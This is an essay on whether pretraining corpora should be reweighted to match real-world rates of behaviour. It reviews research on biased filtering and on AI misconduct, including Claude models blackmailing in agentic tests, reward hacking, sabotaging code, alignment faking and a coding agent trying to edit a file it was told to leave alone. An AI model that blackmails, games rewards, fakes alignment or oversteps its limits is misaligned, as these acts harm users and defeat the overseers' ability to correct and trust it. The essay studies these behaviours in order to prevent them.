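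They considered three explanations: that safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, that it had spread from other parts of post-training, or that safety training had left a gap in which the model fell back on what it learned in pretraining. They favour the third. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of an AI using tools. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had linked good conduct mainly to that name. Further reinforcement learning also reduced the misbehaviour, which makes post-training a less likely cause.

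The other main evidence is that training on new stories changed the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail, yet the model misbehaved significantly less often in the tests. A larger set of stories and other documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

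This is good evidence that documents can change what a model expects an AI system to do, but it doesn't show where the original expectation came from. New stories could reduce blackmail even if the model had learned it from thrillers about people, where cornered characters often resort to it. A direct test would be to remove the stories about evil AI from the pretraining data and check whether the blackmail stopped. Tice and colleagues came closest with their filtered model, but their filter removed much more than fiction, and they tested the model on two-choice questions instead of having it run a company's email.

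### The reasons in the text as well as the acts

Kutasov and colleagues also found evidence that models learn from more than the frequency of good acts. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a temptation much like those in the tests and did not give in. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they added more reasoning about the assistant's values to its answers, the rate fell to about 3%. Importance weights based on the act alone would be the same for both sets of examples.

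A much smaller set of three million tokens worked just as well. It consists of conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the experimenters didn't have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better.

In a smaller Claude model, the improvement from the documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but differences between the experiments could explain it. Anthropic's documents described a character and its reasons, and its reinforcement learning trained the model to avoid harm. OpenAI's documents described single decisions, and its reinforcement learning rewarded correct mathematics and code.

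Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models with tests it knew well, so independent replication would be valuable. Every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation, according to The Next Web, but that result does not rule out other failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in leading models from across the industry, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

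### How little later training can undo it

If post-training can override what a model learned from documents, correcting the frequencies in pretraining data may not matter much for the finished assistant. Baines, Bostock and colleagues examined this in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), using an invented world where an AI system assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They trained their largest model, with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other.

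Both models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew, so the examples did not show which motive was correct. In new cases where the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The difference came from the documents each model had trained on earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, report the same kind of effect: models given identical later training ended up with different values depending on the documents they had trained on before.

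Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The first model then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. Across three models, the mix of examples in this last stage had more influence than large changes in the number of documents.

The model that now followed the charter 13% of the time could still state the charter's rules, and it endorsed them in conversation about as often as before. A developer who checked a reweighted model only by asking about its values could therefore miss a reversal in its behaviour.

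The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The largest model applied two such rules 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them, while a smaller model applied them 37% and 26% of the time. The benefit shrank further when the experimenters removed documents that showed dispatchers applying those two rules and kept only descriptions of the rules. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions once, and they warn that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the experiments. Dispatching crews is also a simple task, and a preference for low prices is very different from a willingness to deceive.

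Later training can remove the effect, even when it is on an unrelated subject. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a version trained on questions and answers about the same subject scored 40%. After further training on 5,000 examples of ordinary instructions, the advantage had disappeared. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers, so the original gap does not show that documents are the better format.

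### Adding examples is different from matching a rate

None of these experiments weighted text to match a measured rate of behaviour. Serrano and colleagues aimed for an even split between answers. In the studies of AI conduct, researchers added examples that favoured one kind of behaviour. In Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour, the AI system always makes the right choice. A corpus matched to the world would also have to show AI systems failing as often as they really do.

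The results also don't show how to calculate how often a model will behave a certain way from how often that behaviour appears in its training data. Synthetic text showing good behaviour lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, while the same amount of text showing bad behaviour raised it by six. A developer aiming for a particular rate would have to train a model, measure its behaviour, adjust the mix and try again.

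The language-model experiments also dealt with how AI systems behave, or how they reason about animals. They did not test whether adding stories about honest clerks would raise a model's estimate of how often people are honest. If a large model has already learned that rate but doesn't use it, as the colour tests suggest may happen, changing the corpus could change the stories it writes without improving its estimates.

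## When does reweighting overcorrect?

Reweighting overcorrects when it pushes a model's behaviour past the intended frequency or distorts something else. Researchers have seen several such failures in models trained on filtered text, and filtering is a form of reweighting that gives some documents a weight of zero. Other failures follow from arithmetic, but nobody appears to have tested for them in a language model whose training data was reweighted to match the world.

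### Correcting the same exaggeration twice

An importance weight is the ratio of how often a behaviour occurs in the world to how often it appears in the corpus, so it corrects for all of the corpus's exaggeration. If a model has already learned to discount part of that exaggeration, applying the full weight overcorrects.

Suppose that 3% of quarrels end in harm in the world and 30% do in the corpus, but that a model trained on the unweighted corpus predicts harm only 10% of the time. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Full weights multiply the corpus's odds of harm by

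(0.03/0.97) ÷ (0.30/0.70) = 0.072.

If the model's odds shrink in the same proportion, they fall from 0.111 to 0.0080, a probability of about 0.8%. The model previously overestimated harm by a factor of 3.3 and now underestimates it by a factor of 3.8.

Developers can avoid overcorrecting by measuring the model before they set the weights. To bring this model from 10% to 3%, the developer has to multiply its odds by 0.28, so harm should make up 10.7% of the weighted corpus instead of 3%. This figure is only a starting point, because a real model's odds may not change in proportion to the odds in the corpus.

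The colour tests by Liu and colleagues show that large models discount one kind of reporting bias, and that the discount depends on model size. With five examples, the smallest GPT-3 model had a correlation of 0.42 with word counts from books and 0.25 with people's judgements. For the largest model, these correlations were 0.56 and 0.62.

Developers usually test data mixes on small models because they cost less to train, but weights that suit a small model could overcorrect a large one. The size of the discount may also depend on the test, as it did for colours. A model might need the full correction when it writes stories and hardly any when a user asks it for a rate, and then no single set of weights would suit both uses. But colours are a simple case, and it is unknown whether models discount reports of murder in the same way.

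### Copying the errors of official statistics

Reweighting can hit its target exactly and still be wrong if the target comes from bad statistics. Suppose 4% of relationships in a population are abusive, but only a quarter of victims tell anyone who keeps records, so the recorded rate is 1%. If 4% of the relationships described in a corpus are also abusive, the corpus already matches the population. A developer who relies on the records would give the accounts of abuse a weight of about 0.25 and make abuse four times too rare. A quarter is realistic, since the 2024 American victim survey found that 24% of rapes and sexual assaults were reported to the police.

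A developer can limit this error by treating the rate in such a record as a minimum. If other evidence suggests that the true rate could be as high as 4%, the developer should reduce the weight of abuse only until it makes up 4% of the corpus. In this example, that means not reweighting the corpus.

Arrest data have a different fault, because they partly reflect where the police chose to look. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated police use of PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction algorithm, in Oakland, California. They ran it on police records of drug crime and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on public health data. Drug crime in the police records was concentrated in a few parts of the city, while drug use appeared much more widespread in the health data, according to *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, published by the non-profit Human Rights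 Data Analysis Group. Estimated drug use was about equal across races, but the algorithm would have sent officers to places where they would target Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, as Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports.

The comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, and drug selling may be more concentrated than drug use. Lum also explains in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the records were a version of the police department's crime reports, not simply a list of arrests. These weaknesses make the size of the bias uncertain, but they can hardly explain why police records and health estimates gave such different maps.

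A developer who used police records to decide how often characters of each race should use drugs would build the pattern of policing into the model. Surveys of self-reported drug use are a better source, though they also contain errors.

Such a bias can also grow. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and Friedler (2017) proved in a mathematical model that when a department sends officers where they have found crime before, it can end up sending them back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes that residents report weaken this loop but do not remove it. They also showed that changing the prediction system's input data can break the loop. A reweighted language model would face the same risk if an agency used it to decide whom to investigate and the developer then based the next weights on the resulting arrests.

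### Removing the wrong text

A reweighting scheme with perfect statistics still fails if it applies the weights to the wrong documents. The best-documented example is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a public collection of 156 billion tokens of web text. Its makers deleted every page containing any word from a list originally compiled to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without this filter to find out what it had removed.

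The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The deleted documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest, probably because a longer text has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues also read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about topics such as same-sex marriage.

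The effect on dialects was larger. Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate which variety of English each document was written in, and found these rates of deletion:

| Variety of English | Share of documents deleted |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

Only 0.07% of documents in the finished corpus were in African American English, but the blocklist was not the main reason. If it deleted 42% of such documents, they had made up only about 0.11% before filtering. The labelling software was trained on tweets, so its labels may be less accurate on web pages, and errors matter a lot for such a rare class. The sevenfold difference in deletion rates is still strong evidence that the list affected writers unequally.

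Giving flagged documents less weight instead of deleting them would reduce this damage but not remove the inequality. If every flagged document had a weight of 0.1, African American English would lose 38% of its total weight and White-aligned English about 6%.

Replacing the list with a trained classifier does not necessarily help. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic after pretraining. One was to train it further on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. Others used a classifier or a second model, trained on such labels, to guide GPT-2's choice of words.

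Xu and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probability to the words people wrote. One method multiplied perplexity on harmless tweets by 2.1 for tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned a minority identity, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger settings widened the gap. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and the strongest setting of another method raised that ratio to almost 400.

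Annotators who did not know African American English often mislabelled it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier learns to associate minority identities with toxicity. The behaviour labels in a frequency-based scheme could be wrong in the same way. If annotators mistook joking insults between friends for hostility, a scheme meant to correct for violence would reduce the weight of friendly talk in some dialects.

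Filters can still treat groups unevenly. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four filters on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the sexual-vocabulary list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). The comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so these percentages are not deletion rates for all text about either group. A list of racial and misogynist slurs showed a small difference in the opposite direction, flagging 3.5% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 5.7% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

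Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences the systems disagreed on, so that figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong.

Developers still filter heavily. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automatically removing sexual and other unsuitable content from a new model's pretraining data. Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists. A developer who uses a classifier should measure its error rates separately for each dialect and topic, and have people read a sample of the text that would lose weight. The developer can also rescale the weights so that each dialect keeps its original share of the data, although mislabelled documents within a dialect would still count for too little.

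### Losing the knowledge of harm

A scheme that correctly identifies harmful text may still remove text the model needs. A model that has read very little about deceit might not recognise a fraudulent invoice, or might believe a user who gives a false reason for a dangerous request. According to this argument, a model has to know what bad conduct looks like, how people excuse it and what it does to the victims in order to judge it.

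Experiments on toxic language give this argument some support. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text from pretraining data made a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at identifying it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding toxic text could make a model easier to correct later. The researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and trained two models at each level.

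They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from a collection called ToxiGen and used software to score the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100. One of the corrections they tried was steering. Li and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, and shifted the activity away from toxicity while the model was writing. The scores for two of the training mixes were:

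| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any correction, the model trained on data that included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but after every correction it was less toxic. The benefit of steering peaked when 4chan made up 10% of the training data and shrank beyond that.

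Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network has fewer internal dimensions than concepts to represent, so some concepts have to share directions. They measure how entangled a concept *i* is by

max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*,

where each **v** is the direction of a concept, as a vector of length one. A value near 1 means that changing one concept also changes another. In a toy network with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in training was more entangled than the others, and became less so as its share of the data grew. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, steering away from it may therefore damage unrelated abilities. The evidence from the full-size models is more modest. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity were on average about one percentage point better at detecting toxicity when 25% of the text came from 4chan, although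 some parts of the network improved more.

Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text to 3.23 in the model trained on 4chan and to 2.88 in the other, so the 2.6 in the table partly reflects worse writing. Weak steering avoids this problem, bringing the 4chan model's score to 16.3 with a loss of only 2.65. The benefit also depends on the correction staying in place. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning on as few as ten hostile examples undid a model's safety training. If that happened to the 4chan model, its users might be left with the more toxic version.

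Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a wider definition of harm in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text for safety and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. After the same post-training, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then trained them briefly on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals. After this training, a model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think the second model had never learned how to respond to harmful material, but they did not test this directly, and a difference of five points is small.

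In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) again found that models trained only on safe text were the least safe when generating text in the standard way before post-training. The safest models started with safe text and, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, were also trained on harmful material that a language model had rewritten with warnings and explanations. A model trained only on safe text also scored 6.0% on a general knowledge quiz, against 12.7% for one whose training included the rewritten material from the start. Both studies involved several of the same researchers and used the same model size and much the same data, so this is not an independent confirmation.

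However, when Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from pretraining, their model chose misaligned actions less often, both before and after post-training. Their model trained on bad examples did improve unusually strongly in post-training, which fits Li and colleagues' idea. But further training on Python code and multiple-choice questions hardly changed the misalignment rates of any of Tice and colleagues' models, so removing text did not make good conduct fragile in this case, though it seems to have done so for Maini and colleagues.

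*Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests how some of these findings could be reconciled. In its experiments, models trained without text related to biological weapons lacked knowledge of the subject and did not easily regain it. *Deep Ignorance* speculates that filtering works for behaviour that requires precise knowledge, such as making a pathogen, and fails for tendencies that don't, such as rudeness or going along with harmful requests. Most behaviour in a reweighting scheme, such as keeping a lost wallet, is of the second kind.

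None of these studies reduced harmful text to match how often harm occurs in the world, which is different from removing it. Even a weight of 0.01 leaves some of every kind of harmful text, and that could be a lot in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The toxic text in Li and colleagues' best mix came to only about two billion tokens. It is unclear whether a model needs a certain amount of harmful text or a certain share. If it needs a share, a very large corpus would not make up for a low weight.

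A developer has several ways to keep the knowledge while making the behaviour rarer:

- The developer can set a minimum weight, just as statisticians trim weights that are too large, and accept that the corpus will miss its target.
- Documents that only explain or condemn harm, such as a guide to spotting fraud, can keep their full weight.
- Labels can replace deletion. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes adding a toxicity score or a short description to each training sample, so that a user can later ask for the non-toxic kind. In Li and colleagues' comparison, models trained in this way scored 22.0 and 19.0 on the ToxiGen prompts but hardly improved on a second set of prompts.
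- A language model can rewrite harmful documents. Maini and colleagues turned the web page for a postcard of a lynching, for example, into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Adding rewritten text to the safest text cut compliance after the mathematics training from 43.8% to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals and moral explanations cut it further, to 20.0%.

Rewriting a document changes its content as well as its weight in training, so the success of rewriting is not evidence that frequency weights alone would work. Rewriting also replaces evidence of how people behaved with a model's account of their behaviour, which a historian might reasonably object to.

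### Applying an average where it does not hold

A rate that is correct for a whole population can be badly wrong for the cases a model deals with. Suppose 0.1% of a bank's payments are fraudulent, but its fraud department sees only payments that an earlier check has flagged, 20% of which are fraudulent. If a flagged payment has a detail that is 50 times as common in fraudulent payments as in honest ones, the probability of fraud is 4.8% starting from the bank-wide rate and 93% starting from the department's own rate. A model that had learned to rely on the bank-wide rate would let most of the fraud through.

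Similarly, a developer's figure for how often an assistant deceives users in ordinary conversations is the wrong starting point for reviewing sessions that a monitor has flagged as suspicious. In both cases, the remedy is to give the model the local rate, or enough information to infer it, and test whether its answers change as they should. A model trained on many situations with different rates is more likely to adjust correctly than one trained on a corpus with a single rate throughout.

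Reweighting can also overcorrect fiction. A detective novel may have hundreds of times the real murder rate, and a developer who corrected this in full would teach the model to write detective novels without murders. Giving recognisable fiction its normal weight avoids this and suits readers, who expect crime in a crime novel. However, fictional frequencies may still influence the model when a prompt doesn't specify a genre. Labelling fiction clearly in the training data should reduce this influence.

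In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini image generator from making pictures of people after it had produced, among other things, racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The failure came from adjusting the system's outputs, not from reweighting its training data, but a reweighted model could overcorrect in the same way if it applied one set of proportions to every context.

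### Judging a person by a group's average

Correct averages can also mislead when a model applies them to individuals. Suppose that 3% of people from the north side of a town steal in a given year, and 1% of people from the south side do. A landlord has 1,000 applicants from each side and uses a model to reject likely thieves. If the model rejects everyone from the north, it turns away 970 honest people along with 30 thieves, and still accepts ten thieves from the south.

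Information about a person can easily outweigh the group average. If honest applicants are nine times as likely as thieves to have a good reference from a previous landlord, a northern applicant with such a reference has a 0.34% chance of being a thief, which is lower than the southern average. A model that answers from the group average alone leaves out the more useful evidence.

Models do make such judgements when asked to. Dodge and colleagues gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose pretraining used C4, 294,000 questions, each comparing people of two ethnicities. One described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which was a bad driver. The question contained no evidence about either woman's driving, but the model had to choose one. Overall, its choices favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arabs.

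In C4, 73.2% of the emotional words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". Dodge and colleagues note that they did not show this difference caused the model's choices. If it did, a gap of under eight percentage points in the tone of text about two groups was enough to produce a consistent preference between two individuals. The gap was 4.5 points in the corpus's *New York Times* articles and zero in its Al Jazeera articles, so changing the mix of sources might reduce the bias.

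Matching a corpus to real crime rates would not stop a model from judging people by their group. Real rates also differ between groups, and a model that has to name one person can pick the one from the higher-rate group every time, even when the difference is small. A developer can check for this by asking the same question twice with only the group changed. If the answer changes, post-training should teach the model to rely on the evidence about the person, and to say that it can't tell when there is none.

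## Should a corpus match the world, improve on it or be left as it is?

The best frequency of bad behaviour in a corpus may depend on whether the developer wants a model that predicts how people behave or one that behaves well. In the diaries that Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan collected, lies made up about 7% of people's communication. A model meant to predict people should predict lies at roughly that rate. But an assistant that lied at that rate and sent a million messages a day would tell 70,000 lies a day, and knowing that people lie as often would do little to reassure its users.

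Predicting people's behaviour also requires intermediate probabilities, but an assistant usually has no reason to vary its own behaviour in the same proportions. The best forecast may be that a clerk has a 40% chance of returning a lost wallet, but an assistant in charge of lost property should return every wallet.

The two aims overlap, because good conduct depends partly on accurate expectations. An assistant that overestimates how often users lie will refuse honest requests, and one that underestimates it will help fraudsters. The aims also share a training method, next-token prediction, which teaches a model what the characters in a text do next. The assistant begins as one more character, so a developer can't assume that stories about people will affect only what the model knows.

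Developers have four broad options: match the world, tilt the corpus towards good conduct, leave the text alone and rely on post-training, or keep everything and label it.

### Matching the world

The main argument for matching is that judgements about particular cases start from a base rate. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a tired 45-year-old woman, a non-smoker with a body mass index of 29, who asks a model how likely she is to have diabetes. To answer well, the model needs an accurate estimate of how common diabetes is among people like her.

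They extend the argument to cause and effect. According to a theorem they cite, a model with the wrong observed frequencies is not guaranteed to predict the effects of an intervention correctly, even if its causal assumptions are right. For example, a model that wrongly predicts that thieves take half of all unlocked bicycles will overestimate the benefit of a lock.

Matching also gives the developer a target that does not depend on its own preferences. Anyone can compare how often murder appears in a corpus with the published murder rate, but there is no similar way to check whether a corpus is virtuous enough.

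It is less clear that matching would give a model this knowledge. In the closest available test, Plečko and colleagues fine-tuned models on samples from the real American datasets, where answers should appear about as often as in the population. They report only limited gains. This suggests that showing a model cases at the right frequency can be a poor way to teach it that frequency. The result doesn't settle the matter, because the test used survey records rather than stories, and fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

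The other objection is that if the assistant learns how to behave partly from text about people, a corpus in which 60% of clerks keep the wallet encourages it to behave badly, even if that figure is accurate.

### Tilting towards good conduct

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for changing the training data in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He claims that training a capable model on essays that predict AI systems will have bad goals makes the model more likely to develop such goals. He proposed measuring the effect in existing models, then comparing remedies on a small scale before a large AI company applies them. He does not want pessimists to stop writing, and doubts that self-censorship would matter among trillions of tokens. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling self-fulfilling misalignment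 still "pretty hypothetical".

Tice and colleagues recommend that developers pretrain for alignment as well as capabilities, mainly by adding text in which AI systems behave well. In their experiments, this worked much better than removing text about AI. They point out that the added documents often show an AI system considering a harmful option and rejecting it, while a model trained on filtered text has rarely seen an AI system face such a choice. Adding good examples to a filtered corpus worked about as well as adding them to an unfiltered one, so developers who add them may not need to delete anything.

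They also see a possible benefit that might not show up in test scores. Early in post-training, a model might pick up a wrong goal, recognise that it is being trained, and pretend to behave well so that training doesn't change the goal. A model that already tends to behave well when post-training starts may be less likely to acquire such a goal, though nobody has tested this.

They also argue that the effects of post-training may not last. In a forum post about the work, Tice and colleagues wrote that harmless further training made models drift back towards the misalignment rates they had before post-training. The tests in their paper showed hardly any drift, so this argument needs better evidence.

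Tilting a corpus towards good behaviour also has limited benefits. OpenAI found that good examples had little advantage over bad ones on questions unlike those in the documents. Tice and colleagues found that good examples gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely.

Adding good data can also hide a problem. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes an experiment that mixed harmful seafood recipes with normal recipes. The model behaved well in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context. A model trained on a corpus tilted towards good behaviour could similarly behave well in ordinary tests and badly when a prompt resembles a thriller about rogue machines. However, the recipes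 directly trained the model to give harmful answers, which is a stronger influence than training on accounts of others' misconduct.

Tilting can also make the model's beliefs less accurate. Developers use some models to monitor others, and a monitor trained mostly on text about trustworthy AI systems may be too slow to flag misconduct. Tilting requires the developer to decide which conduct is good. Tice and colleagues leave that question open and acknowledge that bad actors could use the same technique to instil their own values.

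### Does more text about benevolent AI correct a bias?

In *Could we make LLMs more likely to be benevolent*, Florian Dietz proposes the same remedy, oversampling text that presents alignment as a solvable problem and AI systems as probably benevolent. He defends it as a correction, arguing that pessimistic writing about AI spreads more easily online than optimistic writing. A model trained on the resulting text will therefore underestimate the chance that AI will be benevolent, whatever that chance really is. Post-training begins with the character the model simulates most fluently, so a model that expects AI systems to deceive may start out deceptive and stay that way.

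Virality is one of several plausible sources of bias, and companies' descriptions of their own products bias the corpus in the opposite direction. Without the true rate, nobody can tell whether the corpus as a whole is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Suppose 70% of the AI systems in a corpus are benevolent. If the true figure is 90%, multiplying the odds of benevolence by 3.9 corrects the corpus. But if the true figure is 50%, the corpus was already too optimistic, and the same weights double its error from 20 percentage points to 40.

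Dietz could reply that a developer needs to know only how much virality favours pessimism. If virality doubles the number of pessimistic texts, halving their weight undoes that effect and raises the benevolent share from 70% to 82%. This is a legitimate correction for virality, but the 82% reflects what people would have written without it, not how AI systems behave. Nobody seems to have measured how large virality's effect is. For future systems, "the chance that AI will be benevolent" is also a forecast, because there are no cases to count yet.

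If text about benevolent AI makes models behave better, a developer has a reason to add it whether or not the corpus was biased. The developer should then describe the addition as training for good conduct and judge it by the model's behaviour, since calling it a correction implies a measurement that doesn't exist.

### Why AI systems have no fixed world frequency

When a developer adjusts a corpus to match how often AI systems, rather than people, behave well or badly, each adjustment may change the rates it was meant to match. This happens if the text affects the model's behaviour and that behaviour is counted in the next statistics.

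An invented rule shows how this works. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share of cases equal to half the rate in its corpus plus one percentage point. The developer starts with a corpus in which AI systems misbehave 10% of the time, measures the finished model, and sets the next corpus to match:

| Model | Misbehaviour in the corpus | Misbehaviour by the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 6% |
| Second | 6% | 4% |
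| Third | 4% | 3% |
| Fourth | 3% | 2.5% |

The corpus is wrong every time, though by less and less. The two rates agree only at 2%, because half of 2% plus 1% is 2%. More generally, if the model's rate is *a* + *b* × (corpus rate), the two agree at

*a*/(1 − *b*),

and when *b* is between 0 and 1, each round multiplies the remaining gap by *b*. The meeting point depends heavily on *b*. If *b* were 0.9 instead of 0.5, it would be 10%.

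In this example, a corpus in which AI systems never misbehave would produce a model that misbehaves 1% of the time, half as often as a model trained on the accurate corpus. But it would also wrongly predict that systems like itself never misbehave. A developer therefore has to choose between the most accurate corpus and the best-behaved model, and can't use statistics to decide which matters more.

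Real models need not follow such a simple rule, and more bad examples might even improve the finished model. After post-training, Tice and colleagues' model trained on bad examples throughout did better than their baseline. Suppose that a model's rate of bad behaviour is 5% minus half the corpus rate. A developer who starts with a corpus rate of 10% and resets it to the model's rate after each round would measure 0%, then 5%, 2.5% and 3.75%. The rate would keep alternating above and below 3.3% until it settled there. A corpus with no bad examples would give the worst result, 5%.

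How often AI systems misbehave also changes for reasons unrelated to the corpus, such as better post-training. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave deceptive responses less than half as often as o3, so a corpus weighted to match o3's rate would soon have been out of date. This makes the rate an unstable target for weighting, but developers can still report how often a named system misbehaves in a stated setting, and a model can learn that figure along with its date.

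### Leaving the text alone

The case for leaving the text alone is that later training affects a model's behaviour more. The AI Futures Project publishes scenarios about dangerous AI, and its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* answers critics who say that such scenarios could cause what they describe. It notes that Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant its developer trained, not like a robot in a film. Claude even seemed to share its developer's interest in animal rights, which most writers on the internet care less about. Unintended habits such as flattery also seemed to come more from what post-training rewarded than from old stories.

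The group expects post-training to matter more as developers devote more computing power to it, though it knows of no proof that a larger share of computing power means a larger influence on values. It does not expect the influence to be benign, because training on hard problems could teach a model to treat rules as obstacles. For example, a coding agent at the software company Replit kept looking for ways to edit a file it had been told to leave alone.

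It cites an Anthropic experiment by Hu (2025) as evidence. Claude models trained on invented documents about Claude's tendency to reward hack, or exploit flaws in a test to score well without doing the task, became more likely to do it. Simple post-training aimed at behaviour then removed most of the effect. OpenAI's experiment had a similar result. The models' scores improved on every conversation test of alignment except blackmail as reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming continued, and this training affected the scores more than the choice of documents did.

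A commenter on the AI Futures Project essay objects that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training didn't cover. The commenter suggests that chatbots that encouraged users' delusions were behaving like the manipulative flatterers of literature, such as Iago. Anthropic's preferred explanation of the blackmail results also relies on post-training not having covered the situation. If that is right, post-training can dominate in ordinary use while the pretraining corpus still shapes behaviour in rare cases, which may be the dangerous ones.

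AI Futures Project also calls its own writing "a drop in the ocean". That is a good defence of one essay, but a developer makes decisions about the whole corpus, and Tice and colleagues added documents amounting to 1% of all training tokens. AI Futures Project accepts this distinction. If the effect proves serious, it wants developers to clean their data, and it says a million stories about cooperative AI might then do a lot of good.

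Another argument for keeping the text is that people want AI systems to help prevent AI misconduct. Raemon, a commenter on Turner's essay, wants to use slightly superhuman systems to align far more capable ones, and doesn't see how they could do that without knowing how alignment fails. He also expects very capable systems to rediscover deception for themselves. Turner's concern is that training on the statement that AI systems deceive may strengthen a model's tendency to deceive. He replied that he was never worried about whether a model knows that deception exists.

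Removing all text about reward hacking could backfire, according to a comment on the forum post by Tice and colleagues. The model would probably cheat less at first. But if it later found a cheat during training and was rewarded for it, it would lack the context to recognise the cheat as a fault, so the reward might do more damage. This is only a prediction, but it is a reason to test a filtered model both before and after imperfect reinforcement learning.

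These arguments count more strongly against deleting text than against adding good examples, because adding examples leaves the accounts of failure in place. Developers have also already filtered the text for quality and chosen how much of each source to use, so leaving it alone does not mean leaving it natural.

### Keeping everything and labelling it

Labelling offers a way to pursue both aims with one corpus. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a method called conditional training:

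1. Divide each document into sentences, or into lines if it is computer code.
2. Have an automatic scorer rate each piece, for example for how toxic it is.
3. Put one of two markers in front of the piece, meaning "good" or "bad", depending on whether its score passes a threshold.
4. Train on everything, markers included.
5. When using the model, begin with the "good" marker.

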